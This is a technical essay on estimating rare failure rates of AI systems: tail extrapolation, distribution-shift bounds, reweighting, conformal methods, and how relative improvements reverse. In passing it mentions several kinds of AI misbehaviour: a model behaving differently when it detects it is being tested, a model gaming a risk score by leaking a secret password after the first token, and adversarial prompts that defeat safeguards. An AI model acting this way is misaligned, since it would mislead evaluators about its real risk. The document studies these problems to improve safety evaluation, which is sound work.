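The noise term, T, has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. It arises because the ten highest evaluation scores and the highest deployment score all depend on chance, and it tends to make forecasts too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale that score is on average about 1.8 times rarer. The error is smaller for the lower scores, so the fitted line rises too steeply. In the worked example, this would inflate the forecast for the riskiest of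 1,000 queries about threefold. It may help explain why most of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high. Schwarzer and Niekum derive rarity estimates that remove the average bias, but the random error remains.

Using more than ten scores reduces this noise. For a perfectly straight tail and a deployment set about eight times larger than the evaluation set, using 50 scores instead of ten cuts the squared error by a factor of four to five. But the extra scores come from less extreme queries, and if the tail is curved, they can tilt the line away from the tail's far end.

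The curvature term, C, can have either sign. A straight-line forecast is too high if scores rise more and more slowly with rarity, and too low if they rise faster and faster. The curvature depends on the particular model, unlike the distribution of the noise, so the errors in two models' forecasts may not cancel when an evaluator compares them.

The missing-type term, G, always pushes the forecast down. Suppose 1 query in 5,000 uses a trick that usually defeats the model's safeguards. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about 20. If the evaluation set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary queries. A more flexible curve would not help, because the ordinary queries may carry no information about the trick. Adjusting the forecast by its average past error doesn't help much either, since two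 evaluation sets can look alike even if only one of their deployments contains the dangerous type.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real WildChat prompts that the dataset marks as toxic. They based their risk score on the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried, which came from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families and ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60.

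Forecasts on natural prompts are sometimes too high. Schwarzer and Niekum also applied the method to five scores computed from WildChat conversations, including reply length and a toxicity rating. With 5,000 evaluation prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of the five.

For one of them, again the probability of an offensive first word, the direction of the error depended on the size of the test. With Qwen3-0.6B and prompts flagged as harmful or toxic, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Each deployment set was ten times larger than its evaluation set. The largest exceeded the pool of 121,097 prompts, so it contained repeats, which limited how high its top score could be. Because the error changed direction, an evaluator can't correct the forecasts by always moving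 them the same way.

All three terms assume that evaluation and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. If they don't, the difference between the two tails adds another error, which can be large even when the distributions are similar overall.

### Training a model to be forecastable

To improve forecasts, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment set. They use the evaluation set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, measure the error and adjust the model to reduce it.

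A model could meet this objective by becoming more dangerous, for example by raising its ordinary scores until the line reaches the worst ones. In a version of the experiment that had no protection against this and kept the same division of inputs throughout, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore uses only the parts of each adjustment that would lower an input's risk score. Lowering one input's score can still raise another's, so the researchers also measured the risk after training.

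They tested this on a password game, in which a small Qwen model must not reveal a secret word. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually had none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. On passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to leak less, adjusting the original forecasts afterwards, or doing both reduced it by a factor of less than 6. The method and the training to leak less each lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

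The advantage was smaller in a second test, where an agent crossed a grid with occasional traps. Training for forecastability reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and training only for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. When Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected each forecast using its past errors, the reduction was a factor of 52 with forecastability training and 26 with performance training.

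They also tried the password game with a distribution shift, drawing evaluation prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment prompts from the others. This raised the original model's squared error from 3.1 to 13.8. Training with the same mismatch reduced the error by a factor of 59, about the same factor as without a shift. But the training used samples from the shifted distribution, so this doesn't show that the method would work under an unexpected shift.

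The first training runs on real toxic prompts improved the forecasts, but the models stopped giving usable answers and mostly produced asterisks, so Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence. A later version, designed to change the model as little as possible, kept ordinary answers intact and reduced the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. In the example where the forecast had been too low by a factor of about 60, training brought it to within a factor of two.

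Training against a risk score can also make the score a less reliable measure of risk. In the password game, the score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could improve its score by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a four-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 after the first token, while the trained model leaked it in none.

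The method needs a deployment-sized set of scored inputs for training, which an evaluator with a small test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum expect it to be most useful when a developer needs many later forecasts from small sets of similar inputs. They tested models of up to eight billion parameters, and only on new inputs of the kinds used in training. The forecast could still be too low if a dangerous type of input is missing from the training data as well.

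### When counting is better

Extrapolation isn't always more efficient than counting failures. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) compares how many samples different methods need to estimate a small probability p to within 10%, with 95% confidence. Direct counting takes about 480/p samples, or 480 million for a probability of one in a million.

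An evaluator who knows which family of distributions the data come from may need far fewer samples. For an exponential distribution, Ahn and colleagues' formula gives about 150,000 samples for the same one-in-a-million probability. This comparison is more favourable to the Gumbel-tail method, because the method assumes that the upper tail of the scores is exponential. The reduction would still depend on the tail being exponential and on fitting the whole distribution instead of ten points.

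Evaluators rarely know which family of distributions the data come from. A common method from extreme value theory, peaks over threshold, fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which data exceed a high threshold. This family can represent heavy tails, and the fit estimates how heavy the tail is. Ahn and colleagues found that estimating tail heaviness accurately takes so many samples that counting was more efficient for probabilities of around one in a million or higher, even when the data followed a generalized Pareto distribution. When the data came from a different heavy-tailed distribution, more than a billion samples were not enough to estimate a probability of about one in a million to within 10%, at any threshold they tried.

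The choice of distribution family can matter more than the amount of data. In another of their examples, a dataset has a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. A normal distribution puts the probability of a value above 16.3 at about 4 in a million, while a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the same data puts it about 1,000 times higher.

These results don't refute the Gumbel-tail method. Ahn and colleagues studied heavy tails and required errors below 10%, whereas Jones and colleagues regard a forecast within a factor of ten as useful. Jones and colleagues also get more information from each query, because they measure its probability of failure instead of recording whether a single attempt failed. But counting failures also takes fewer trials when the evaluator accepts a larger error. Estimating a failure rate p to within a factor of two with 95% confidence takes about eight failures,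 or 8/p trials, which is 800,000 trials for a rate of 1 in 100,000 and eight million for one in a million.

An evaluator who can run that many trials should count failures, because counting requires no assumption about the shape of the tail. With only 1,000 queries, extrapolation at least gives a rough estimate.

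## How input changes move a tail error rate

The methods so far estimate a failure rate for inputs like those in the test. In deployment the mix of inputs is usually different, and even a small difference can change a tail error rate a great deal. To see why, divide the inputs into failure types, groups in which failures share a cause and a similar frequency. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of the inputs and the system fails on a fraction qᵢ of them, the tail error rate is

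μ = Σ pᵢqᵢ.

Suppose assistant A overpays half of all refunds for bookings made with a travel voucher, and 0.01% of conversations involve such bookings. They produce 5 of A's 30 serious failures per 100,000 conversations (0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005). If a promotion raises the share of voucher bookings to 0.1%, they produce 50 failures per 100,000, and A's total rate rises from 30 to 75. The extra 45 failures lower A's accuracy by at most 0.045 percentage points, from 97.00% to about 96.96%. A test before the promotion could easily have missed the problem, because a sample of 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of including no voucher bookings.

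Even a large shift in inputs can leave the tail error rate unchanged. This would happen if half of all conversations moved from one type to another with the same failure rate. The size of a shift therefore matters less than whether it makes the inputs on which the system fails more common.

### Changed inputs and changed behaviour

A rate can also change because the system fails more often on the same inputs. Using a prime for deployment, the total change is

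μ′ − μ = Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ)qᵢ + Σ pᵢ′(qᵢ′ − qᵢ).

The first sum comes from the mix of inputs and the second from the system's behaviour. In an earlier example, assistant B failed in 0.2% of refunds with a currency conversion, which were 1% of conversations, and in 1 in 100,000 of the other conversations. If the share of these refunds triples, B's overall failure rate rises from 3 to 7 per 100,000. It also rises to 7 if the share stays at 1% but a slower exchange-rate tool triples B's failure rate on these refunds. If both happen, the overall rate rises by 16, to 19 per 100,000. The first sum accounts for 4 of that increase and the second for 12.

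When only the mix of inputs changes, statisticians call it covariate shift. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants a language model to summarise doctors' notes but only has graded summaries from another hospital. The two hospitals may see different proportions of flu and heat exhaustion cases, but a good summary of any given note is the same at both.

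Eshra and colleagues created a nearly pure case of covariate shift when they varied the vocabulary of their artificial prompts. Each open model always chose its most likely next token, so it always gave the same response to the same prompt. When the researchers used a small Qwen model's vocabulary instead of the tested model's own, the estimated rate of runaway responses fell from 54.5% to 0.93% for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B but rose from 1.9% to 9.0% for Mistral-7B. For Qwen3-14B, which has the same vocabulary as the small model, the two estimates were 0.33% and 0.39%.

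Behaviour on the same input can change for reasons outside the model. When Eshra and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 through a commercial service, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of their prompts. A service with a different filter could have a different failure rate on the same prompts. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. If it fails less often on requests that look artificial, the test will underestimate the failure rate even when the mix of requests matches real use.

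An evaluator can define the input more broadly, to include tool results, standing instructions and any other text the model receives. A tool slowing down then counts as a change in the mix of inputs. But this doesn't make the problem easier, because the test may have contained no inputs with slow tools.

### How much a limited shift can raise the rate

If behaviour on each input stays the same, a limit on how far the mix can change also limits the tail error rate. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the test distribution and P′(x) its probability in deployment. In the simplest case, no input becomes more than Γ (gamma) times as common. Then

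μ′ = Σ P′(x)q(x) ≤ Σ ΓP(x)q(x) = Γμ,

where q(x) is the chance of failure on input x. If Γ is 3, assistant B's rate can rise from 3 to at most 9 per 100,000. This is the same argument that Wu and Hilton use for their very wide test distribution, where Γ is a million.

The limit has to hold for every input, however rare. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, consider this untenable in many cases, since it rules out any deployment distribution with a heavier tail than the test distribution. The usual alternatives limit an average over all inputs. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio P′(x)/P(x) over deployment inputs:

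KL = Σ P′(x) log[P′(x)/P(x)].

With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The order-2 Rényi divergence averages the ratio itself and then takes the logarithm:

D₂ = log Σ P′(x)[P′(x)/P(x)].

(Birrell and colleagues divide this by 2, so a value of 0.1 here would be 0.05 in their notation.)

A third measure, total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. The table shows how high three failure rates could go when each measure in turn is limited to 0.1. In the first row, the limit applies to the logarithm of the ratio for every input, so Γ is 1.105.

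| Limit on the shift | Ceiling for a rate of 10% | Ceiling for 3 in 100,000 | Ceiling for 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1.105 | 11% | 3.3 in 100,000 | 1.1 in a million |
| Order-2 Rényi divergence of 0.1 | 33% | 0.58% | 0.11% |
| KL divergence of 0.1 nats | 26% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Total variation distance of 0.1 | 20% | 10% | 10% |

A KL divergence of 0.1 lets a 10% failure rate rise to 2.6 times its original value, but it lets a rate of one in a million rise 12,000-fold. To find the ceiling, suppose that all failing inputs become more common by the same factor and everything else becomes slightly less common, which is the cheapest way to raise the rate. The new rate r then satisfies

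r log(r/μ) + (1 − r) log[(1 − r)/(1 − μ)] = 0.1.

For μ = 10^-6, the solution is about 1.2%. The failing inputs have a ratio of about 12,000, whose logarithm is 9.4. Because they make up only 1.2% of deployment, they add 0.11 to the average. The slightly lower probability of the other inputs subtracts 0.01.

The Rényi divergence is much more sensitive to such a change, because it averages the ratio without first taking its logarithm. The same shift would have an order-2 divergence of about 5, fifty times the limit. The ceiling for this measure comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

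μ′ ≤ √(μ e^(D₂)).

With μ = 10^-6 and D₂ = 0.1, the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.1%. The formula is simplified, so its bound is looser than necessary, and the highest rate actually possible is 0.03%.

Birrell and colleagues derive a family of such bounds from Rényi divergences of different orders. Their main point is that limiting the average log ratio is enough for ordinary quantities, but rare events require limits on all its moments, which capture how often the ratio is very large. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios. For example, if the order-10 divergence is at most 0.1, a rate of one in a million can rise to at most about 4.4 in a million. For common events the KL bound is often lower, as in the table's 10% column. Birrell and colleagues recommend using the smaller of the two bounds, since both are easy to compute.

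A KL limit guarantees that a failure rate of one in a million at most doubles only if the limit is below about 4 × 10^-7 nats. An evaluator would need millions of deployment inputs to detect a shift that small, even knowing exactly which change to look for, and counting the failures directly would take about as many. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, for forecasts of the riskiest input, no KL limit, however small, bounds the error from a shift if the deployment can be arbitrarily large.

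The higher-order limits are also hard to justify from data. Birrell and colleagues applied their method to 124 lithium-ion batteries that researchers had charged and discharged until they failed. A standard distribution fitted to the lifetimes gave an average failure rate of 0.00153 per cycle. This average depends heavily on the few early failures. Birrell and colleagues used resampling to estimate the KL divergence between the fitted and true distributions at about 0.074, and assumed that early failures followed a power law. Under these assumptions, the failure rate could be as high as 0.00194, or 27% above the original estimate. A different assumption about the tail gave a similar limit of 0.00198, but there were too few early failures to check either assumption.

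### Reweighting the test to the deployment mix

An evaluator who knows the deployment mix can weight each test input by how likely it is in deployment relative to testing, w(x) = P′(x)/P(x), instead of assuming the worst case. Importance sampling uses the same kind of weight, but here the evaluator has to use the existing test inputs and can't choose ones that are more likely to cause failures.

Suppose 1% of the 100,000 conversations in B's test involved a currency conversion, compared with 3% in deployment. Each conversation with a currency conversion gets a weight of 3, and every other conversation gets a weight of 0.98. If B failed in two conversations with a currency conversion and one without, its estimated failure rate in deployment is (2 × 3 + 0.98)/100,000, or about 7 per 100,000.

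Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw²,

which *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* traces to work on covariate shift from 2008 and 2015. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) uses it as a warning sign: when it is far below the number of test inputs, a few heavily weighted inputs dominate the result. If conversions were half of deployment and 1% of the test, they would have a weight of 50, and 100,000 test conversations would have an effective sample size of about 4,000.

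Effective sample size can overstate an estimate's precision when failures are rare. With B's weights of 3 and 0.98, it is 96,000, as if reweighting had barely reduced precision. But most of the estimated failures come from the 1,000 conversions, each with a weight of 3. Random variation in the number of failures among them makes the estimate only as precise as a direct test of about 37,000 conversations from the deployment mix.

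The effective sample size is approximately n × e^(−D₂), where D₂ is the Rényi divergence, so a divergence of 0.1 reduces it by only about 10%. By the previous bound, a shift of that size could raise a rate of one in a million more than 300-fold. An evaluator should therefore compute the precision from the weights of the failures, or of the inputs most likely to fail, and not only from the weights of the whole test.

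In practice the evaluator has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to distinguish test inputs from deployment inputs. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives an input a probability c of coming from deployment, the input's estimated weight is c/(1 − c). The deployment inputs don't need to be graded. But if a dangerous type of input appears only twice in the classifier's training data, there is little evidence for whether its weight should be 1 or 10.

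*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that weights estimated from data that include the test inputs can produce less random variation in large samples than the true weights. If the test contained 900 conversions instead of the expected 1,000, the true weight of 3 would count them as 2.7% of deployment. A weight based on the actual count, 3.33, restores the correct 3%, but the evaluator still has only 900 conversions in which to observe failures.

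Reweighting can't correct for inputs that the test never contained. Suppose 0.1% of B's conversations in deployment involve a new type of voucher, and B fails in half of them. These add 50 failures per 100,000 conversations, but the estimate stays at about 7 because the test has no such conversations to reweight. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem, because the other weights hardly change. Formally, the method requires overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in deployment must have some probability in the test distribution. Even with overlap, reweighting can't account for an input so rare in the test distribution that the actual test contains no examples.

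### Guarantees for the worst outcomes

Another group of methods gives upper limits on the severity of failures, whatever the shape of the severity distribution. In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) sort the losses, or severity scores, from a test. For each observed loss, they compute a lower limit on the share of all cases that are no worse. These lower limits all hold at once with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. Inverting them gives an upper limit on every quantile of the loss, and averaging those upper limits over the tail gives an upper limit on conditional value at risk.

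The method assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the deployment distribution. It also has the same limit as the rule of three. With 95% confidence, up to about 3/n of cases could have a higher loss than the worst of n observed losses, and the method has to assign those cases the maximum possible loss. With 3,500 test cases and losses between 0 and 1, the upper limit on the average loss in the worst 1 in 1,000 cases would be at least 0.86, even if every observed loss were zero.

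Zollo and colleagues use these limits to choose a system prompt for a chatbot. They tried 20 prompts with Flan-T5-XXL, an open Google model, and scored the toxicity of its replies to 3,500 user queries. They required that, with 95% confidence, at least 92.5% of replies have a toxicity score of 0.05 or lower. The most helpful prompt among those that passed also met this requirement on new queries, but the most helpful prompt overall did not. The requirement still allows 7,500 replies per 100,000 to score above 0.05. The method can use stricter quantiles, but the number of graded replies needed grows as it does for direct counting.

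To handle covariate shift, they use a classifier to estimate a range for each weight and take its midpoint. They keep each graded test case with a probability proportional to its weight, so the remaining cases roughly match the deployment mix. Then they compute the limit as before and raise it to allow for errors in the weights. If the test has n cases and the largest weight is b, only about n/b cases remain. If b is 50, a test of 100,000 cases shrinks to about 2,000. If none of those is a failure, the rate could still be as high as 150 per 100,000, which is 50 times the limit for a failure-free test of the same original size without a shift.

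They tested this by using 40,000 scored queries from a general dataset to predict toxicity on 38,961 queries that people had written to provoke harmful replies. The upper limit that ignored the shift was 0.00078 for the median toxicity score, slightly below the actual median of 0.00083. The corrected limit held, but at 0.01541 it was about 19 times the actual median. Both limits were for the median, and a test provides far more information about the median than about the worst 1 in 10,000.

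Conformal prediction, a related family of methods, relies on ranks. Suppose an evaluator has measured the severity of n test conversations, and a new conversation comes from the same distribution. The new one is equally likely to have any severity rank among the n + 1, so the chance that it is worse than all the others is at most 1/(n + 1). After 100,000 test conversations, the next one therefore has at most a 1 in 100,001 chance of exceeding the highest severity observed.

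*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses an example with two groups of inputs to explain why the conformal guarantee fails under covariate shift. If the group with lower scores is more common in the test than in deployment, the level comes out too low. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a version that weights each test score by P′(x)/P(x). Its guarantee holds if there is overlap and the system's behaviour on each input stays the same, though *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the guarantee is exact only when the weights are known.

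The method also gives the new input a weight and treats its unknown severity as infinite. With 100,000 test conversations, a new conversation with a weight of 3 receives about 3 parts in 100,000 of the total weight, so the method can't give it a finite severity level with a chance of exceedance below about 3 in 100,000. A type that was absent from the test has an infinite weight, so the correct result is an infinite level, which at least warns the evaluator. But a classifier trained on a few examples of such a type may give them an ordinary weight, and the method then produces a finite level with no valid guarantee.

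These guarantees are averages over all the tests an evaluator might have run, so the level from one test may be too low. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, bounds the error for a given test. The bound depends on a measure equivalent to the order-2 Rényi divergence, and on the average weight in the most heavily weighted part of deployment, a part whose size equals the accepted chance of exceedance. In B's case, the average weight is only 1.04 over all of deployment, but it is 3 over the most heavily weighted part for any accepted chance up to 3%. This supports judging a reweighted tail by the weights within it.

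These methods also apply to a tail error rate, because it is the average of a loss that equals 1 when severity reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) uses this conversion to turn limits on average loss into limits on quantiles. It also bounds how far its guarantee can weaken under any shift, in terms of total variation distance. That distance covers outcomes as well as inputs, so the bound allows for changed behaviour. But as the earlier table shows, such a bound is seldom useful for rare failures. To keep a rate of one in a million below two in a million, the distance would have to be no more than one in a million.

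A newer method, *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026), bounds quantiles without requiring the user to choose a confidence level, but it still assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution.

### Systems tested under another operating profile

A nuclear protection system shuts down a reactor when pressure, temperature or another measurement leaves its safe range. Each time it has to act is called a demand. Engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that the computer-based system at Britain's Sizewell B power station fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The usual calculation assumes that each class of demand, such as a particular kind of equipment fault, is as common in the test as in operation, but engineers often don't know which emergencies will occur, or how often.

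Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, remove that assumption. Suppose a system passes nᵢ tests in each class i without a failure, and its unknown failure probability in that class is qᵢ. The chance of this clean result is approximately e^(−Σnᵢqᵢ). For 95% confidence, they allow every combination of failure probabilities under which the chance is at least 5%, so Σnᵢqᵢ can be at most 3. The operational failure rate is Σpᵢqᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of class i in operation. This is highest when all the failures are in the class with the most demands in operation relative to its tests, which gives the upper bound

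3 × max(pᵢ/nᵢ).

If the mix of classes is the same in both settings, this bound is the rule of three. Otherwise, the bound is multiplied by the largest factor by which any class becomes more common. That factor is Γ from the earlier bound, applied to classes instead of individual inputs.

In one example, a system passes all 3,000 tests, only six of which are in the rarest class. The upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1% if the mix of demands stays the same. If the rarest class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, the formula gives an upper bound of 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, because after six passed tests the failure probability in that class could still be as high as 39%.

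Adding tests of the rarest class is an efficient way to lower the bound. Adding 300, which increases the total number of tests by 10%, lowers the worst bound for a shift of 10 percentage points to 0.22%. Adding 300 to each of the five classes, or 1,500 tests in all, keeps the bound at 0.1% for any shift in which no class gains more than 10 points.

If an evaluator knows only that no class will make up more than a share p_max of inputs, showing that the overall failure rate is below r takes 3p_max/r failure-free tests of each class. For example, if there are ten types of refund and none will be more than 30% of conversations, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 9,000 failure-free tests of each type, or 90,000 in total. If the mix were known, 30,000 would be enough.

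By the same reasoning, a class with no tests could have a failure probability as high as 100%, so the bound must include its whole share of deployment. If new types of request make up at most 1 in 10,000 conversations, they could add as many as 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, however well the system did on other types.

The formula applies only to tests without failures. If a test has failures, the bound under a new mix depends on where they occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers records that give the number of failures but not the modes in which they occurred. For two failures and two possible modes, it calculates the assessor's confidence under each of the three possible splits and uses the lowest. Recording the mode of each failure would avoid this loss of confidence without more testing.

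### Which assumptions can be checked

Ungraded inputs from deployment are enough to check some of these assumptions, at least in part.

| Method | Assumption about deployment inputs | What ungraded inputs can show |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile risk control without weights | Same distribution as the test | That the distributions differ, but not that they are the same |
| Limit of Γ | No input becomes more than Γ times as common | Whether it holds for listed types that are common enough to count |
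| KL or Rényi limit | The average change is small | Large changes, but not small ones in rare inputs |
| Reweighting and weighted conformal prediction | Overlap with the test, and correct weights | Examples of missing overlap, and weights for common types |
| Bishop and Povyakalo's bound | The share of each class is within a known range, and the mix within each class stays the same | The share of each class, and large changes within it |

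Reviewers can check whether a test covers the inputs seen in deployment without knowing which outputs fail. If they sample 30,000 deployment inputs at random and find a similar test input for each, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 deployment inputs lack a similar test input. This result depends on what counts as similar. Two refund requests may look alike to a reviewer even though only one contains wording that causes a failure. Comparing the share of each topic in the test and in deployment has the same weakness, because a dangerous type of input can become ten times as common within a topic while the topic's share stays the same.

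All the methods in the table also assume that the system responds to the same input in the same way in testing and in real use, which an evaluator can't check from a record of inputs alone. To check it, an evaluator can run a sample of deployment inputs in the test environment and compare the graded results with those from real use. For rare failures, this takes as much data as comparing two systems. An evaluator would need about 780,000 graded conversations from each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting that B's failure rate is 6 per 100,000 in real use and 3 per 100,000 in the test environment. Differences in common behaviour, such as how often a tool times out or the model refuses a request, can be found with far fewer conversations, and they can show that the test environment is unrealistic before any serious failure occurs.

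## When a relative change carries over to deployment

A shift in inputs often changes the error rates of the two systems being compared by different factors. In the earlier refund example, a promotion for voucher bookings raised assistant A's rate from 30 to 75 per 100,000. If assistant B never overpays on vouchers, its rate stays at 3 and the relative change falls from 0.1 to 0.04, although neither assistant has changed. A promotion for bookings that B handles badly would raise the relative change.

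### The failure-weighted average

Suppose type i makes up a share pᵢ of the inputs, A fails on a fraction aᵢ of them, and B fails on a fraction bᵢ. The relative change is

R = Σ pᵢbᵢ / Σ pᵢaᵢ.

If A sometimes fails on every type, each bᵢ can be written as aᵢ × (bᵢ/aᵢ), which gives

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ, where rᵢ = bᵢ/aᵢ and wᵢ = pᵢaᵢ / Σ pⱼaⱼ.

Here rᵢ is the relative change within type i, and wᵢ is the share of A's failures that come from type i. The overall relative change is therefore an average of the rᵢ, weighted by A's failures and not by inputs. Medical statisticians use the same identity. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, prove that a treatment's risk ratio is the average of the risk ratios in each patient group, weighted by each group's share of the bad outcomes that occur without treatment.

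If every type improves by the same factor, the ratio is the same on any mix of these types. In one of Colnet and colleagues' examples, blood-pressure treatment cuts the five-year risk of a stroke from 20% to 12% in one group of patients and from 1.5% to 0.9% in another. The risk ratio is 0.6 in both groups, so it is 0.6 in any mixture of them.

The ratio also stays the same if A's failures keep coming from the same types of input in the same proportions. If every type on which A fails became five times as common, for example, both rates would rise fivefold. Colnet and colleagues describe another case, in which the type ratios vary but are statistically independent of how often A fails on each type. The relative change then equals the average of the type ratios over all inputs, so it changes only if that average does. Such independence is unlikely for AI systems if developers concentrate on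 fixing the most frequent failures.

In all other cases the ratio can change, but it can't fall outside the range of the type ratios, because it is an average of them. If only the input shares change and the type ratios run from 0.05 to 0.5, B will fail at most half as often as A in any deployment made up of those types.

This limit does not hold if B has types of failure that A never has. Those types have no weight in the average and no finite ratio, but they still add Σ pᵢbᵢ/μ_A to the relative change, where the sum covers the new types and μ_A is A's overall rate. This term can be arbitrarily large.

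### How an improvement can reverse

Consider a different pair of systems, an old version A and a new version B, with two failure types. Neither system fails on any other input.

| | Share of inputs | A fails on | B fails on | A's failures per 100,000 | B's failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, type X | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 1 |
| Test, type Y | 0.01% | 10% | 20% | 1 | 2 |
| Test, total | | | | 11 | 3 |
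| Deployment, type X | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 1 |
| Deployment, type Y | 0.2% | 10% | 20% | 20 | 40 |
| Deployment, total | | | | 30 | 41 |

On the test distribution, B fails 73% less often than A. In deployment it fails 37% more often. The type ratios are 0.1 for X and 2 for Y throughout, but Y's share of A's failures grows from 1/11 to 2/3:

(10/11 × 0.1) + (1/11 × 2) = 0.27, and (1/3 × 0.1) + (2/3 × 2) = 1.37.

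Only 0.19% of the inputs have moved from one type to another. B loses its whole advantage once type Y reaches 0.09% of inputs.

Of 100,000 test inputs, about ten are of type Y, and on average A fails on one of them and B on two. Those failures are far too few to show that B is worse on type Y, even if the test is large enough to show that B is better overall.

B's failures are more revealing than the ratio. Type Y accounts for a small part of A's failures but two thirds of B's. When one type becomes k times as common and the other failure types keep their shares, a system's failure rate is multiplied by

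1 + (k − 1) × (that type's share of the system's failures).

With k = 20, A's rate rises 2.7-fold and B's 13.7-fold. The same pattern arises whenever an update improves some types much more than others, because the remaining failures are concentrated in the types that improved least. If those types become more common, the improvement will be smaller than measured.

A limit on the shift also limits how much the relative change can move. If no input becomes more than Γ times as common or Γ times as rare, B's rate can rise by at most a factor of Γ and A's can fall by at most the same factor. The relative change can therefore rise or fall by at most a factor of Γ². With Γ = 3, a relative change of 0.1 could become at most 0.9, so B would still be better, but a relative change of 0.5 could become as high as 4.5, which would make B worse. This limit covers failure types new to B, as long as the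 inputs that cause them already had some probability in the test distribution.

An evaluator can often estimate the deployed ratio before releasing B. If A is already in use, the evaluator can estimate the weights from A's failures and the ratio for each failure type from a test that oversamples that type. Suppose a company has logged 30 failures by A, 10 of type X and 20 of type Y. The estimate is 1.37, and the uncertainty in the mix alone gives a 95% interval of about 1.05 to 1.69. Colnet and colleagues describe this strategy for applying a trial's results to new patients. It requires the treatment's effect within each group and the outcomes of untreated patients in the new population, but no new trial. For AI systems, the estimate again misses any failure type new to B, because A's log contains no examples of it.

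### Ratios, odds and probits

When types are unknown, people often assume that some overall measure of the difference between two systems will stay constant. The forecast depends on which measure they choose. Suppose system A fails on 0.1% of test inputs and system B on 0.01%, and deployment is harder for both.

| Assumption | A in deployment | B in deployment | A's rate divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
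| Both rates rise 20-fold | 2.0% | 0.20% | 10 |
| Both odds rise 20-fold | 1.96% | 0.20% | 9.8 |
| Both probits rise by 1 | 1.83% | 0.33% | 5.6 |

For a failure rate p, the odds of failure are p/(1 − p). The probit of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. It is −3.09 for 0.1% and −3.72 for 0.01%. Adding 1 to both probits leaves the distance between them at 0.63, but the same distance gives a smaller ratio between the rates nearer the middle of the curve. Adding another 1 would reduce the ratio to 3.2. In an easier deployment, with both probits 1 lower than in the test, the ratio would grow to about 18.

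Odds and rates give nearly the same answer when failures are rare. Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006), in *Authors' Reply*, a letter about a medical study, explain this by writing the odds ratio as

(p₁/p₀) / [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)].

The odds ratio is the risk ratio multiplied by a factor that is close to 1 when both risks are low. Risks of 2.5% and 1% have a risk ratio of 2.5 and an odds ratio of 2.54. According to *Distributional interaction*, the gap between the two ratios becomes appreciable as the baseline risk approaches 10%. For two tail error rates below 1%, the ratios differ by at most about 1%.

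The difference between odds and probability can still matter for individual inputs, some of which may fail almost every time. Suppose an update divides the odds of failure by ten on every input. If each input fails with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the tail error rate falls by 90%. If all the failures come from inputs that fail 99% of the time, the odds on those inputs fall from 99 to 9.9, which lowers their failure probability to 91% and the tail error rate by only 8%.

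### The dispute over risk ratios and odds ratios

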